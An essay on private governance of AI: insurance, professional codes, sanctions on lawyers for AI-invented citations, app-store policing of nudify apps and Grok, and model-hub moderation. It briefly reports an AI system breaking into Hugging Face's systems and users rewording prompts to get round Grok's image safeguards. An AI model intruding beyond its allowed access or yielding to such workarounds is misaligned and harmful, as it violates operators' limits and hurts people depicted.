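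A blanket exclusion is a poor way to enforce a safety standard because it treats careful and careless developers alike. It may still make some companies more cautious about using AI, because they bear more of their own losses. It also creates demand for specialist insurers that examine a system before covering it. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling such cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses how well an AI system works at the outset, and the policy can pay out if errors later rise above the initial level.

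The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone further by combining a standard, an audit and insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, requires technical tests of the product itself. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' professional body now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's data security controls. The package includes new tests every quarter, which suits products that change as often as AI agents do. Desai praises the package, but her firm sells this kind of AI assurance.

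This combination could solve part of the problem that Gujarat exposed. If AIUC's standard is too lenient, the insurance should lose money, and whoever bears the losses will want the standard tightened. That incentive is weaker if AIUC earns commissions while other insurers carry the risk, or if large claims are so rare that years pass before anyone learns the standard was too lenient. Companies can also shop for insurers, and one that demands expensive controls may lose business to a rival that asks fewer questions. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, makes a broader version of this argument, finding that insurers often do less to reduce their customers' risks than theory predicts.

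Insurance also depends on legal liability, since an insurer has no risk to price if no court would make the developer pay. Courts have barely begun to settle when AI developers are liable. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action after its AI broke into the systems of the model hub Hugging Face. Broad protection from lawsuits, of the kind SB 813 offered, would reduce the demand for insurance and make the private regulator's judgement matter more.

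Insurers have the least influence over the largest harms. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. With that limit, an insurer would pay no more for an accident that causes $30 billion of damage than for one that causes $300 million, so the premium gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. The developer's own losses are also limited to what it owns. Requiring developers to buy more insurance would cover more of the damage only if insurers were willing to sell it. Nuclear reactor operators share the cost of major accidents that exceed their individual insurance, but only because an act of Congress requires them to.

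## Professional associations

Unlike auditors and insurers, which put pressure on companies, professional associations put pressure on individuals, who may fear losing a career more than their employer fears a fine. An association's code can end a career only where the law requires a licence to do the work. Lawyers and doctors cannot practise without a licence, but a programmer expelled from a computing society can keep the same job.

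Private associations still matter in the licensed professions. The American Bar Association, which lawyers join voluntarily, writes model rules of conduct. State courts adopt versions of those rules and punish lawyers who break them. Engineering is only partly licensed. An American engineer needs a licence to approve the design of a public bridge, but most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, and almost nobody needs a licence to write software.

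### The ACM and IEEE codes

The two best-known societies in computing are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE's members pledge to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. ACM's code, last revised in 2018, is more specific about AI. Members must take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning, and if they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must either keep reassessing them or not deploy it. Applied strictly, that rule would cover much of what AI companies do.

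Under the enforcement procedures ACM had in force in 2022, a case starts with a complaint, normally filed within 180 days of the violation. The chair of the ethics committee can drop the complaint at his or her sole discretion. If the chair finds a violation and the member disputes it, the case goes either to ACM's Council, where three-quarters of all Council members must vote for a penalty, or to a panel of three. Penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals in between. IEEE can also censure, suspend or expel a member.

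A publishing ban could seriously hurt an academic, who needs papers to win promotion, but it would hurt an engineer at an AI company much less. Delimiter's *A code of ethics in IT* (2015), a commentary on the Australian Computer Society's code, notes that job advertisements rarely mention any credentials and concludes that the code has a "total lack of teeth".

ACM also keeps its proceedings confidential, although it may announce the result to members. Communications of the ACM reports that some people in the field want ACM to disclose more of its findings. They have a good case, because a member who never hears of a violation cannot learn what the code forbids in practice. No AI developer is publicly known to have lost membership in either society over an unsafe product.

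### Does reading the code change anything?

A code without serious penalties could still work if it changed how people think. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

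Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or "unsure". The dilemmas involved issues such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and taking code home. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Knowing what happened to Volkswagen may have put the 19 off, but students who follow the news may also differ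 from their classmates in other ways.

The null result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. On the dilemma about a developer's responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 59 per cent of those who did not. By a standard calculation, the true rate among those who saw the code could be anywhere from about 6 points lower to 31 points higher. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, which may have had some of the same effect as the code. And the participants reported what they would do, with no boss or deadline to contend with.

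Nobody appears to have directly repeated the experiment since. It was modelled on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no effect. However, McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two in which they did not. Giving developers the ACM code probably has little effect by itself, but nobody has measured the size of that effect.

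Developers have begun to write rules of conduct for the AI agents that write code for them. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) examined 40,079 instruction files for such agents and found ethics-related statements in 39 per cent. These statements mostly concern the software's developers and maintainers, while public codes such as ACM's aim to protect users and society. Whether the agents obey the statements has not been tested.

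### A lawyer's false citations, from brief to suspension

Lawyers sometimes cite court cases that chatbots have invented. *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, shows the possible consequences.

Mike Sethi and William Rounds, immigration lawyers in California, represented a family seeking asylum. Sethi signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed invented or misplaced quotations to two real ones. A law graduate without a licence had drafted the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases. The government's lawyers did not point out the fakes in their reply.

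Rounds noticed the two non-existent cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to replace them with real cases with similar names, and called the mistakes typographical. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was "possible". The judges granted the family's petition anyway. They also looked at Sethi's briefs in other cases, found more invented citations, and ordered both men to explain why they should keep the right to practise before the court.

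In June 2026 the court suspended the lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each, as ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports. They also had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases, according to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, a law firm's commentary.

Sethi broke the rules by signing and filing a brief he had not checked. The judges stressed that using AI broke no rule, and that he would still have been in violation if a human had made up the cases. Most of the punishment was for the denials. The court said it might have imposed less if the two men had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief.

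The suspension covered only the Ninth Circuit, but on 1 July the Board of Immigration Appeals also barred Sethi from appearing before it, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. Sethi argued that his clients would suffer. Writing for the board in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*, Mullane (2026) rejected the argument as speculative and kept the suspension at six months. Sethi's firm mainly handles immigration cases, so the suspension bars him from most of its business. No computing society can trigger further sanctions in this way, because no court or employer has to act on an ACM expulsion.

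Bar associations can also start disciplinary proceedings themselves. In Ohio, the Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association filed a complaint against a lawyer over five client matters, one of which involved four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal judge had already fined her $7,500, none of which she had paid by her disciplinary hearing. In November 2026 the state's supreme court suspended her indefinitely, though largely for failings unrelated to AI.

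### Have sanctions slowed the false citations?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The pace has slackened this year:

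| Quarter of 2026 | New cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to about 23 November | 117 |

The last figure will rise, because the quarter had more than a month left and some decisions take time to reach the database. The fall of about 19 per cent between the first and third quarters is better evidence.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. The timing supports him, because cases kept multiplying for more than two years after American judges began fining lawyers for invented citations in 2023. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), by the software vendor Vaquill, draws on the same database and counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. But penalties became harsher at about the same time as the tools improved, so the totals cannot separate their effects.

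Charlotin's data could help test whether discipline works by comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves, who use many of the same chatbots but have no licence to lose. If discipline is working, lawyers' cases should be falling faster than everyone else's. People who represent themselves probably account for most of the cases, since American Legal Blogger (2026) counts licensed lawyers in only 496 of the 1,598 recorded by June.

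Fewer fake cases may not mean fewer errors, either. A judge can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to find that a brief misstates it. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed in February that the problem is now often this subtler kind of error.

Deterrence also works badly on people who do not know they are breaking a rule. Few lawyers would knowingly risk their careers to save an hour of research. Most of those caught seem to have been careless, so a heavier penalty helps only if it makes lawyers check their work.

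### Doctors

Medical boards take a position similar to the Ninth Circuit's. The Federation of State Medical Boards, an association of the public bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 that holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. A doctor should be able to give a medical reason for following an AI recommendation. If the doctor cannot, the treatment may fall below the accepted standard of care even if the patient recovers.

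The American Medical Association, which doctors join voluntarily, places more responsibility on software developers. It wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, which would often be the developer. This position protects the association's own members, but is reasonable when a hospital has bought the system and the doctor cannot inspect it.

Medicine has no well-known counterpart to *Lnu*. A bad diagnosis is much harder to trace to a chatbot than a fake citation is. A medical board usually learns of the mistake from a complaint months later and needs another doctor to judge whether it was unreasonable.

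In both professions, only the user can be disciplined. Sethi lost six months of practice, but no bar or medical board has authority over the engineers who built the tool that generated his fake cases.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Some scholars want engineers to be individually licensed. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma set out a detailed version of this proposal in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Engineers would need accredited training and a licence to build commercial AI. Independent bodies would write a code of conduct and could suspend engineers, and injured people could sue engineers for malpractice.

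A professional duty is attractive because it would follow an engineer from one employer to the next and give her grounds to refuse an order. If told to skip a safety test, she could answer that she would lose her licence, and her manager could not simply hand the job to a colleague, who would face the same risk. At Volkswagen, some engineers raised objections with management but did not take them to the authorities. A professional duty to report might have led them to do so, though they would still have been risking their jobs.

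Licensing also keeps people out. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated that it reduces the number of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. AI research has drawn heavily on physicists, mathematicians and the self-taught, some of whom would not have taken an accredited course. Practitioners who control entry may also use that power against competitors, as the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling against North Carolina's dental board illustrates.

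It is also unclear what the exam would test. ACM came out against licensing software engineers around 2000, partly because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature. The national council that writes American engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers asked for the licence, so few engineers wanted it. An AI exam would be harder still to write. A bridge engineer's exam covers calculations that have kept bridges standing for decades, but researchers do not yet have reliable methods for aligning or monitoring the most capable AI models.

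The most serious objection is that engineers do not make the most important decisions. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that many ethical questions, including whether to build a particular tool, are for the company to decide rather than its developers. An executive set on releasing a model could also move the work to a country that requires no licence.

A narrower scheme would license only the person who approves a model's release, much as the Ninth Circuit held Sethi responsible for the brief he signed, regardless of who had drafted it. This would keep very few people out of the field, and it would still apply when AI agents had written most of the code. But the company would choose and pay the person who signs, as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their auditors, so it could look for someone likely to approve the release.

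## App stores: review, threats and removal

Engineers don't need a licence to release an AI app, but Apple and Google must each approve an app before it can enter their app store. Both companies ban apps that undress people in photographs. Outsiders nevertheless found such apps in both stores in January, April, July, October and November 2026. Each time, the companies removed some of the apps after others had pointed them out.

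### From submission to appeal

A developer sends Apple the finished app with a description, screenshots and answers to the questions that set its age rating. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (February 2026 version) also require the developer to give the reviewer a working login and keep the app's servers running during the review. Apple scans the app for malware and has people test it. Google Play also combines automated checks with human review.

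If Apple rejects an app, the developer can fix and resubmit it, argue with the review team or appeal, though Apple also decides the appeal. Apple also reviews updates, but it won't delay a bug fix for an app already in the store over a violation unless the violation involves the law or safety.

Complaints from users, journalists or officials can lead Apple to review an approved app again. Apple can then demand changes, remove the app or close the developer's account, which also removes the developer's other apps. To get the account back, the developer must submit a written plan of improvements and carry it out. Apple closed about 193,000 developer accounts in 2025 for violations of all kinds, according to *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026).

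The volume of submissions limits how closely reviewers can examine each one. 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that 'do not add value'* reports that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said in June 2026 that developers were sending in well over 1,000 submissions an hour. Giving each one 13 minutes, the average that Michael Veale cited, would take about 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. A reviewer can try only a few prompts on an image generator in 13 minutes, while a user who wants a nude picture can keep trying for hours.

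### What a reviewer cannot see

An AI image app often runs its model on the developer's server. The phone sends a photograph and an instruction, then displays the picture the server returns. The developer can swap the model, loosen its filter or add an undressing template without sending the store an update. A reviewer therefore sees only how the server responded to a few requests on one day.

Many apps break the rules without any such trick, because their developers never built a working safeguard. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another's body. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that 109 of them would put a face on a nude body and another 16 refused only some attempts. At most 30 refused every time. None of the apps advertised itself as a nudify app, so a reviewer who read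 only the descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

Some developers try to deceive app reviewers. In November 2026, WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 web domains and apps that posed as ordinary services, such as language lessons or workout coaching. Under certain conditions, the apps loaded a page that turned users' photographs into explicit images and videos, including scenes of rape. The network had operated for about a year and at times published dozens of apps a week. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, writes that the network was traced to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology.

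A researcher who analyzed the app's code found that after each download, the app sent the server details such as the user's location and language, and the server decided which version to show. Clicking an advertisement on one of Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version. An Apple employee who opened the app from the review queue wouldn't have clicked an advertisement, so they would probably have seen the language lessons.

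*Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes these findings and concludes that app review can only police this kind of bait-and-switch afterwards, not prevent it. That seems right about review before release. But Apple and Google could do much more of the policing themselves by retesting approved apps on ordinary phones, in several countries, after clicking the apps' own advertisements. Such tests would resemble the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors. They would miss some apps, but a developer earns nothing unless customers can find the hidden feature, and a tester can follow the same route.

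The 19 apps that Apple removed in November, as AppleInsider reported, belonged to this network. The 400 includes websites as well as apps, so dividing 19 by 400 would not give the share of apps removed.

### Grok in January 2026

At the start of 2026, users of X prompted Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and some of the pictures were of children. On 9 January, three Democratic senators published a letter asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X dealt with the violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, in public and in court, that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after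 government pressure.

Apple made no public comment. It replied to the senators in a letter dated 30 January, which NBC News obtained in April. By Apple's account, the dispute went as follows:

1. Apple found that X and Grok both violated its guidelines and demanded a content moderation plan from their developers.
2. xAI submitted an update. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
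3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations", in the words quoted by MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), but that Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After more changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

Grok stayed in Apple's store throughout. Rejecting an update blocks only the new version, so people could still download the old one. That same month, a search for "nudify" in the store returned Grok as the first result below an advertisement.

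The Next Web connects Apple's demands with a confusing series of restrictions that xAI announced in January. The company limited image editing to paying subscribers, made it harder to edit pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some places. MacRumors calls Apple the instigator of the changes. Apple's threat probably contributed to them, but the evidence for its influence comes from Apple, which had good reason to show the senators that it had acted. British, European and Californian authorities were also investigating, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Nobody outside the companies can tell which pressure led to which restriction.

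The restrictions reduced the problem but did not end it. NBC News found that users could get around some of them by rewording their prompts. iGeeksBlog's *Apple told Grok to fix deepfake issues or risk App Store removal* cites a separate NBC report that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people without their consent in some cases, though less often than before. xAI says it strictly prohibits using Grok this way. Sherman notes that both stores still carried Grok in December 2026, and that Virginia and Oregon had just sued Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over the images.

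### Three searches for nudify apps

The Tech Transparency Project, part of the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, searched both app stores three times in 2026. Its researchers tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They asked image and video generators to undress the women, and face-swap apps to put the women's faces on nude bodies.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
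| Where the apps came from | Searches for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from CNBC | Top ten results for seven search terms | First 15 results for 14 search terms, on accounts for a 13-year-old |
| Apps that could undress women | 47 on Apple's store, 55 on Google's | 18 of 46 on Apple's, 20 of 49 on Google's | 135 across both |
| Total downloads of the apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
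| Total revenue of the apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals soon afterwards | Apple 28, Google 31 | Apple 15, Google 7 | Some by each company |

In January, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. Its definition was broad, covering apps that put a woman in a bikini and a few that the researchers couldn't test for free but that displayed undressing templates. Other cases were harder to dispute. AI Dress Up, which Google's store rated suitable for all ages, blurred the nude picture it had made, warned of adult content and then offered a "tap to view" button. WonderSnap's iPhone version blocked a request to remove a woman's top, but its Android version carried it out. The developer evidently had a working filter and hadn't applied it to both versions.

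Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, although the researchers counted 27, and it warned other developers to fix theirs. Google removed 31. Each company removed somewhat more than half of the apps on its list.

The second study, from April, examined whether the stores lead people to these apps. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that about 40 per cent of the apps in the search results could undress women. The top result in three of the Apple searches was an advertisement for a nudify app, according to 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*. Apple sells and places those advertisements. When a researcher typed "AI NS", autocomplete in Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and that search led to several more nudify apps, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Google's suggestions led to fewer such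 apps.

Apple removed 15 of the "nudify" apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Google later said it had suspended many of them and was still investigating. Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to 'nudify' apps despite banning them* (2026) reports that new apps appeared within months of the January removals.

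**October.** For the third study, researchers set up two Apple and two Google accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports that the four accounts together had access to 135 nudify apps. With parental controls on, the Apple account could still download 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps From Apple and Google* (2026). The controls did little because both stores base age ratings largely on what developers tell them. Requiring stores to check users' ages, as some American lawmakers want, wouldn't help much if an app's rating was false.

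By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the researchers still found apps through harmless phrases such as "AI photo editor". This casts some doubt on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's finding that common searches turned up nudify apps in March but not in June. The stores may have blocked the searches and left many of the apps in place. Blocking a search term still helps somewhat, because it stops a curious teenager who doesn't know what else to type.

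The apps that Apple and Google removed during the October study kept working on the test phones, so removal stopped new downloads but did not stop people who already had the apps from using them.

The three counts can't show whether the problem grew, because each study used different searches. They also include only apps that passed review. Nobody outside Apple and Google knows how many nudify apps the companies reject before release, so the studies can't show what share the reviewers catch.

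### What the revenue figures mean

As with Grok, the download and revenue totals for the other apps include ordinary use. DreamFace, one of the apps in the January study, also makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos. The 135 apps on October's list averaged about 41 million downloads each, so some must be very popular general-purpose apps. AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated the totals.

The $3.9 billion was the apps' revenue, but Sherman misread it as money that Apple and Google had made. The stores take a commission of up to 30 per cent, so they could have earned at most $1.17 billion from it.

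For January's apps, the same calculation gives Apple and Google a combined $35.1 million (0.3 × $117 million) over the apps' lifetimes, assuming that AppMagic's figure is what customers paid. Their actual commission was probably lower, because both companies charge many small developers 15 per cent. Only an unknown part of that commission came from abuse. Advertising would add to the companies' income from the apps.

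Apple's yearly revenue is more than $400 billion, so it has little to lose by banning apps like these. The effort of finding them better explains why they stay. Apple would have to test thousands of photo editors repeatedly, and most of that effort would go to apps that earn it almost nothing.

### San Francisco's demands and Apple's new rules

On 16 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, most of which advertised themselves as face-swapping tools. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* reports that he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" unlawful sales of deepfake pornography, because they carried the apps, handled the payments and kept a share. He also demanded that they stop handling payments for the developers and regularly check for replacement apps. He gave them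 28 days to explain how they would comply.

Google said it had removed all five apps and suspended hundreds of others with nudify features. Apple's response covered seven of the eight apps. It said it had removed three and was closing their developers' accounts, and had told four other developers that their apps would be removed if they didn't fix them.

Chiu threatened civil penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each app as one violation, the minimum for all 13 would be $325,000, a trivial sum for either company. If it counted each sale or each image, the total could reach many millions. The regular reviews would probably do more good than the penalties, since a developer can change an app's behaviour the day after Apple approves it.

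Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October study. The section on user-generated content now names nonconsensual intimate imagery and covers AI apps that create content. A new guideline, 2.5.19, forbids apps that behave one way during review and another afterwards. Apple acknowledged that it had long prohibited both. In its February guidelines, it had already banned "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and warned that it could expel developers who broke the rules badly or repeatedly.

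Rijo noticed that Apple's announcement was firmer than its guideline. Apple announced that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" such imagery. The guideline requires a filter and makes developers responsible for removing violations, but a developer who ignores a warning only "may be considered" in breach of Apple's code of conduct, which leaves Apple discretion over enforcement.

The guidelines also provide that, before removing an app, Apple asks the developer to take down the offending content and submit a plan for improvement. These steps weren't in the February guidelines for user-generated content, but ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, had recorded them by June. They closely resemble what Apple did with Grok in January. Apple seems to have turned its handling of one very large developer into a procedure for all developers.

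Clearer wording is unlikely to achieve much by itself. In January, Google's policy already banned apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", while Apple's guidelines barred content that was offensive or "just plain creepy". Yet the researchers found more of the apps on Google's store than on Apple's. Finding the apps is harder than writing clear rules. In an earlier case, Apple removed three apps that advertised nonconsensual nudes only after 404 Media sent it links to them.

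### Why small apps disappear and Grok stayed

Apple removed 28 much smaller apps in the same month that it gave xAI several chances to fix Grok. Some of the difference is justified. People use Grok mostly for things other than nudifying photos, and removing it would have punished them too. xAI had engineers who could improve its safeguards and a business that depended on staying in the store. By contrast, a developer who disguises a nudify app as a language course has already lied to the reviewer and can soon return under another name.

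Apple doesn't remove every small app immediately. It warned some developers in January and four more in July. Bizo Mobile, the Polish company behind AI Dress Up, admitted that its app shouldn't have behaved as it did and released an Android version with stronger filters while the January study was still under way.

But Apple also had more to lose by removing Grok than by removing Bodiva, which is harder to defend as a reason for treating them differently. Bodiva, an app that undressed a test picture at the tap of a button, had little more than 10,000 downloads, so few people would complain if it were removed. Removing Grok would have angered far more users and cost Apple its commission on their subscriptions. It might also have ended in court, because xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, and could have presented a ban as further evidence.

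Small developers can't deter removal in this way, and some complain that they don't learn what they did wrong. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, describes an account closure notice sent to an AI photo developer that included no app name, date or screenshot. In posts that Tsai quotes, he writes that a separate fraud team used to decide such cases, but that since about mid-2026 reviewers have closed accounts themselves, with no apparent check from outside their team. He no longer works at Apple, so he is judging from the notices developers receive. If he is right, a reviewer who is tired of a developer's repeated submissions can now also decide whether that developer is dishonest.

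Hoodline's *Bay Area X-Rated Chatbot Maker Smacks Apple With App Store Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a start-up making sexually explicit chatbots sued Apple, alleging that Apple removed the start-up's apps without warning and froze more than $500,000 in payments. Apple has long banned pornography. But a start-up, unlike xAI, can go bankrupt while it waits for an answer.

When an app causes harm, app stores should treat its size as a reason to act quickly as well as a reason for patience. Grok did so much harm because so many people could use it, so giving only the largest developers extra time allows delays where they hurt the most people. Apple also kept its threat of removal private, so other developers couldn't learn from it that even a famous app might be removed.

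Short of removing Grok, Apple could have paused new downloads or hidden the app from searches for "nudify". The best option, which Apple is not known to have requested, was for xAI to switch off the editing of people's photographs until the safeguards passed a test. xAI could have done that on its own servers without waiting for Apple to approve an update, and people could have kept using Grok for other things.

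## Model hubs

xAI could have switched off Grok's photo editing at any time because the model ran on its own servers. A model hub gives models away, and it can't call back a file that someone has downloaded. But hubs also run many models on their own servers for anyone with a web browser, and there they have much of the control that xAI had over Grok. The largest hub, Hugging Face, has used little of it.

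### What a hub hosts

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million demonstrations, which it calls Spaces. These figures come from *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Some models are complete sets of weights, while others are small add-ons. In an image-editing Space, a visitor uploads a photograph, types an instruction and gets a new picture back without installing anything.

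Other hubs have different specialities. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mostly hosts software code but has models too, and Civitai concentrates on image generation.

### A model is a tool as well as a file

A moderator can usually see what is wrong with a picture, but can tell little from a model file without running it, and even then the output depends on the request. For example, the same image editor can restore a damaged family photograph or create fake nudes of the people in it.

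In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) set out three ways a hub could judge a model: by what its developer intended, by how people are known to have misused it, or by what it could do. Intention is the easiest to check because the name and description often reveal it, but an uploader can write an innocent description. To learn of misuse, the hub has to track how people use the model elsewhere. Judging models by what they could do would catch the most harmful ones, but it would also catch nearly every general-purpose image model.

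In 2022, Hugging Face had to decide how far to restrict a language model trained on hateful posts, before it had a content policy that covered the case. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had trained the model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and then shared it on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without its one-click demonstration. His staff eventually blocked all access because they couldn't find a licence or access rule that would limit the model to research. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used it to study how to detect hate speech.

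### The tools available to a hub

| Tool | What the hub does | What remains after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the file or blocks its page | Saved copies still work, and users can upload them again |
| Gated access | Makes users log in, accept terms or wait for approval | A record of who took the file, if they gave their real details |
| Licence | Lets the developer forbid certain uses | A legal claim, if the developer discovers the breach and pursues it |
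| Documentation | Asks for a "model card" describing intended uses and limits | Advice that users can ignore |
| Scanning | Searches descriptions and sample images for signs of a breach | Nothing |
| Filter on a demonstration | Blocks certain requests or results | Nothing, because the user can run the model without the filter |

Gating works best when somebody checks the applicants. For Meta's Llama 2, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list supplied by an outside party. For most gated models, Hugging Face passes on users' contact details without verifying them. Even a strict gate fails if one approved user shares the file. Meta restricted the first LLaMA model to researchers, but a copy soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

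Scanning and review often depend on the uploader's honesty. In 2023 Civitai promised that a human would check new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a child. The uploader decided whether to mark the model, so anyone could avoid the check by leaving it unmarked.

Material that a hub removes can also remain available. In 2019 GitHub quickly took down copies of DeepNude, software that generated fake nude images from photographs of women, but Gorwa and Veale still found several there four years later. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model they liked in case the site deleted them. Civitai later sold a "Vault" feature that kept a private copy of a model available even after the site had removed the original.

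### Two singing models of Xi Jinping

Developers increasingly attach licences that restrict how people may use a model. Hugging Face promoted the OpenRAIL family of licences, which forbid uses such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The share of Hugging Face's models under an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.5 per cent in September 2022 to almost 10 per cent four months later. The company says it may restrict any content that breaches an applicable licence, so it can enforce rules written by others.

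In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that could make China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. It cited a ban by the developers of the underlying voice software on using it for "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company also cited its own rule against impersonating people without their consent. But it still hosted models that did essentially the same with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. Weeks before the removals, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site.

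The company publishes the removal requests it receives, but it blacked out part of the request about one Xi model and published no request for the other. After journalists wrote about the case, it restored some of the text and said the request came from the holder of the software's rights. That may be true, and although the inconsistency looks bad, no public evidence shows that a Chinese official asked for the removals. In 2021, GitHub received a similar request from Chinese authorities, who cited harm to "national honor and interest". GitHub published the request and apparently left many of the voice models available outside China.

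A ban on "political activities" is a poor rule for a hub to enforce, no matter who asks it to. The ban covers satire that is legal in most democracies, and a hub that enforces it for some politicians and not others is taking sides. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs recognise only licences on an approved list, with terms that someone could realistically enforce. They also propose "evidence packs", standard forms setting out what a person must show to have a model removed. These would help small hubs that cannot test every model themselves, and would make it harder to get a model removed with a vague complaint.

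### Counting the models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the largest count of models that imitate real people. It covers every model that users had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Not all the people they imitated were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

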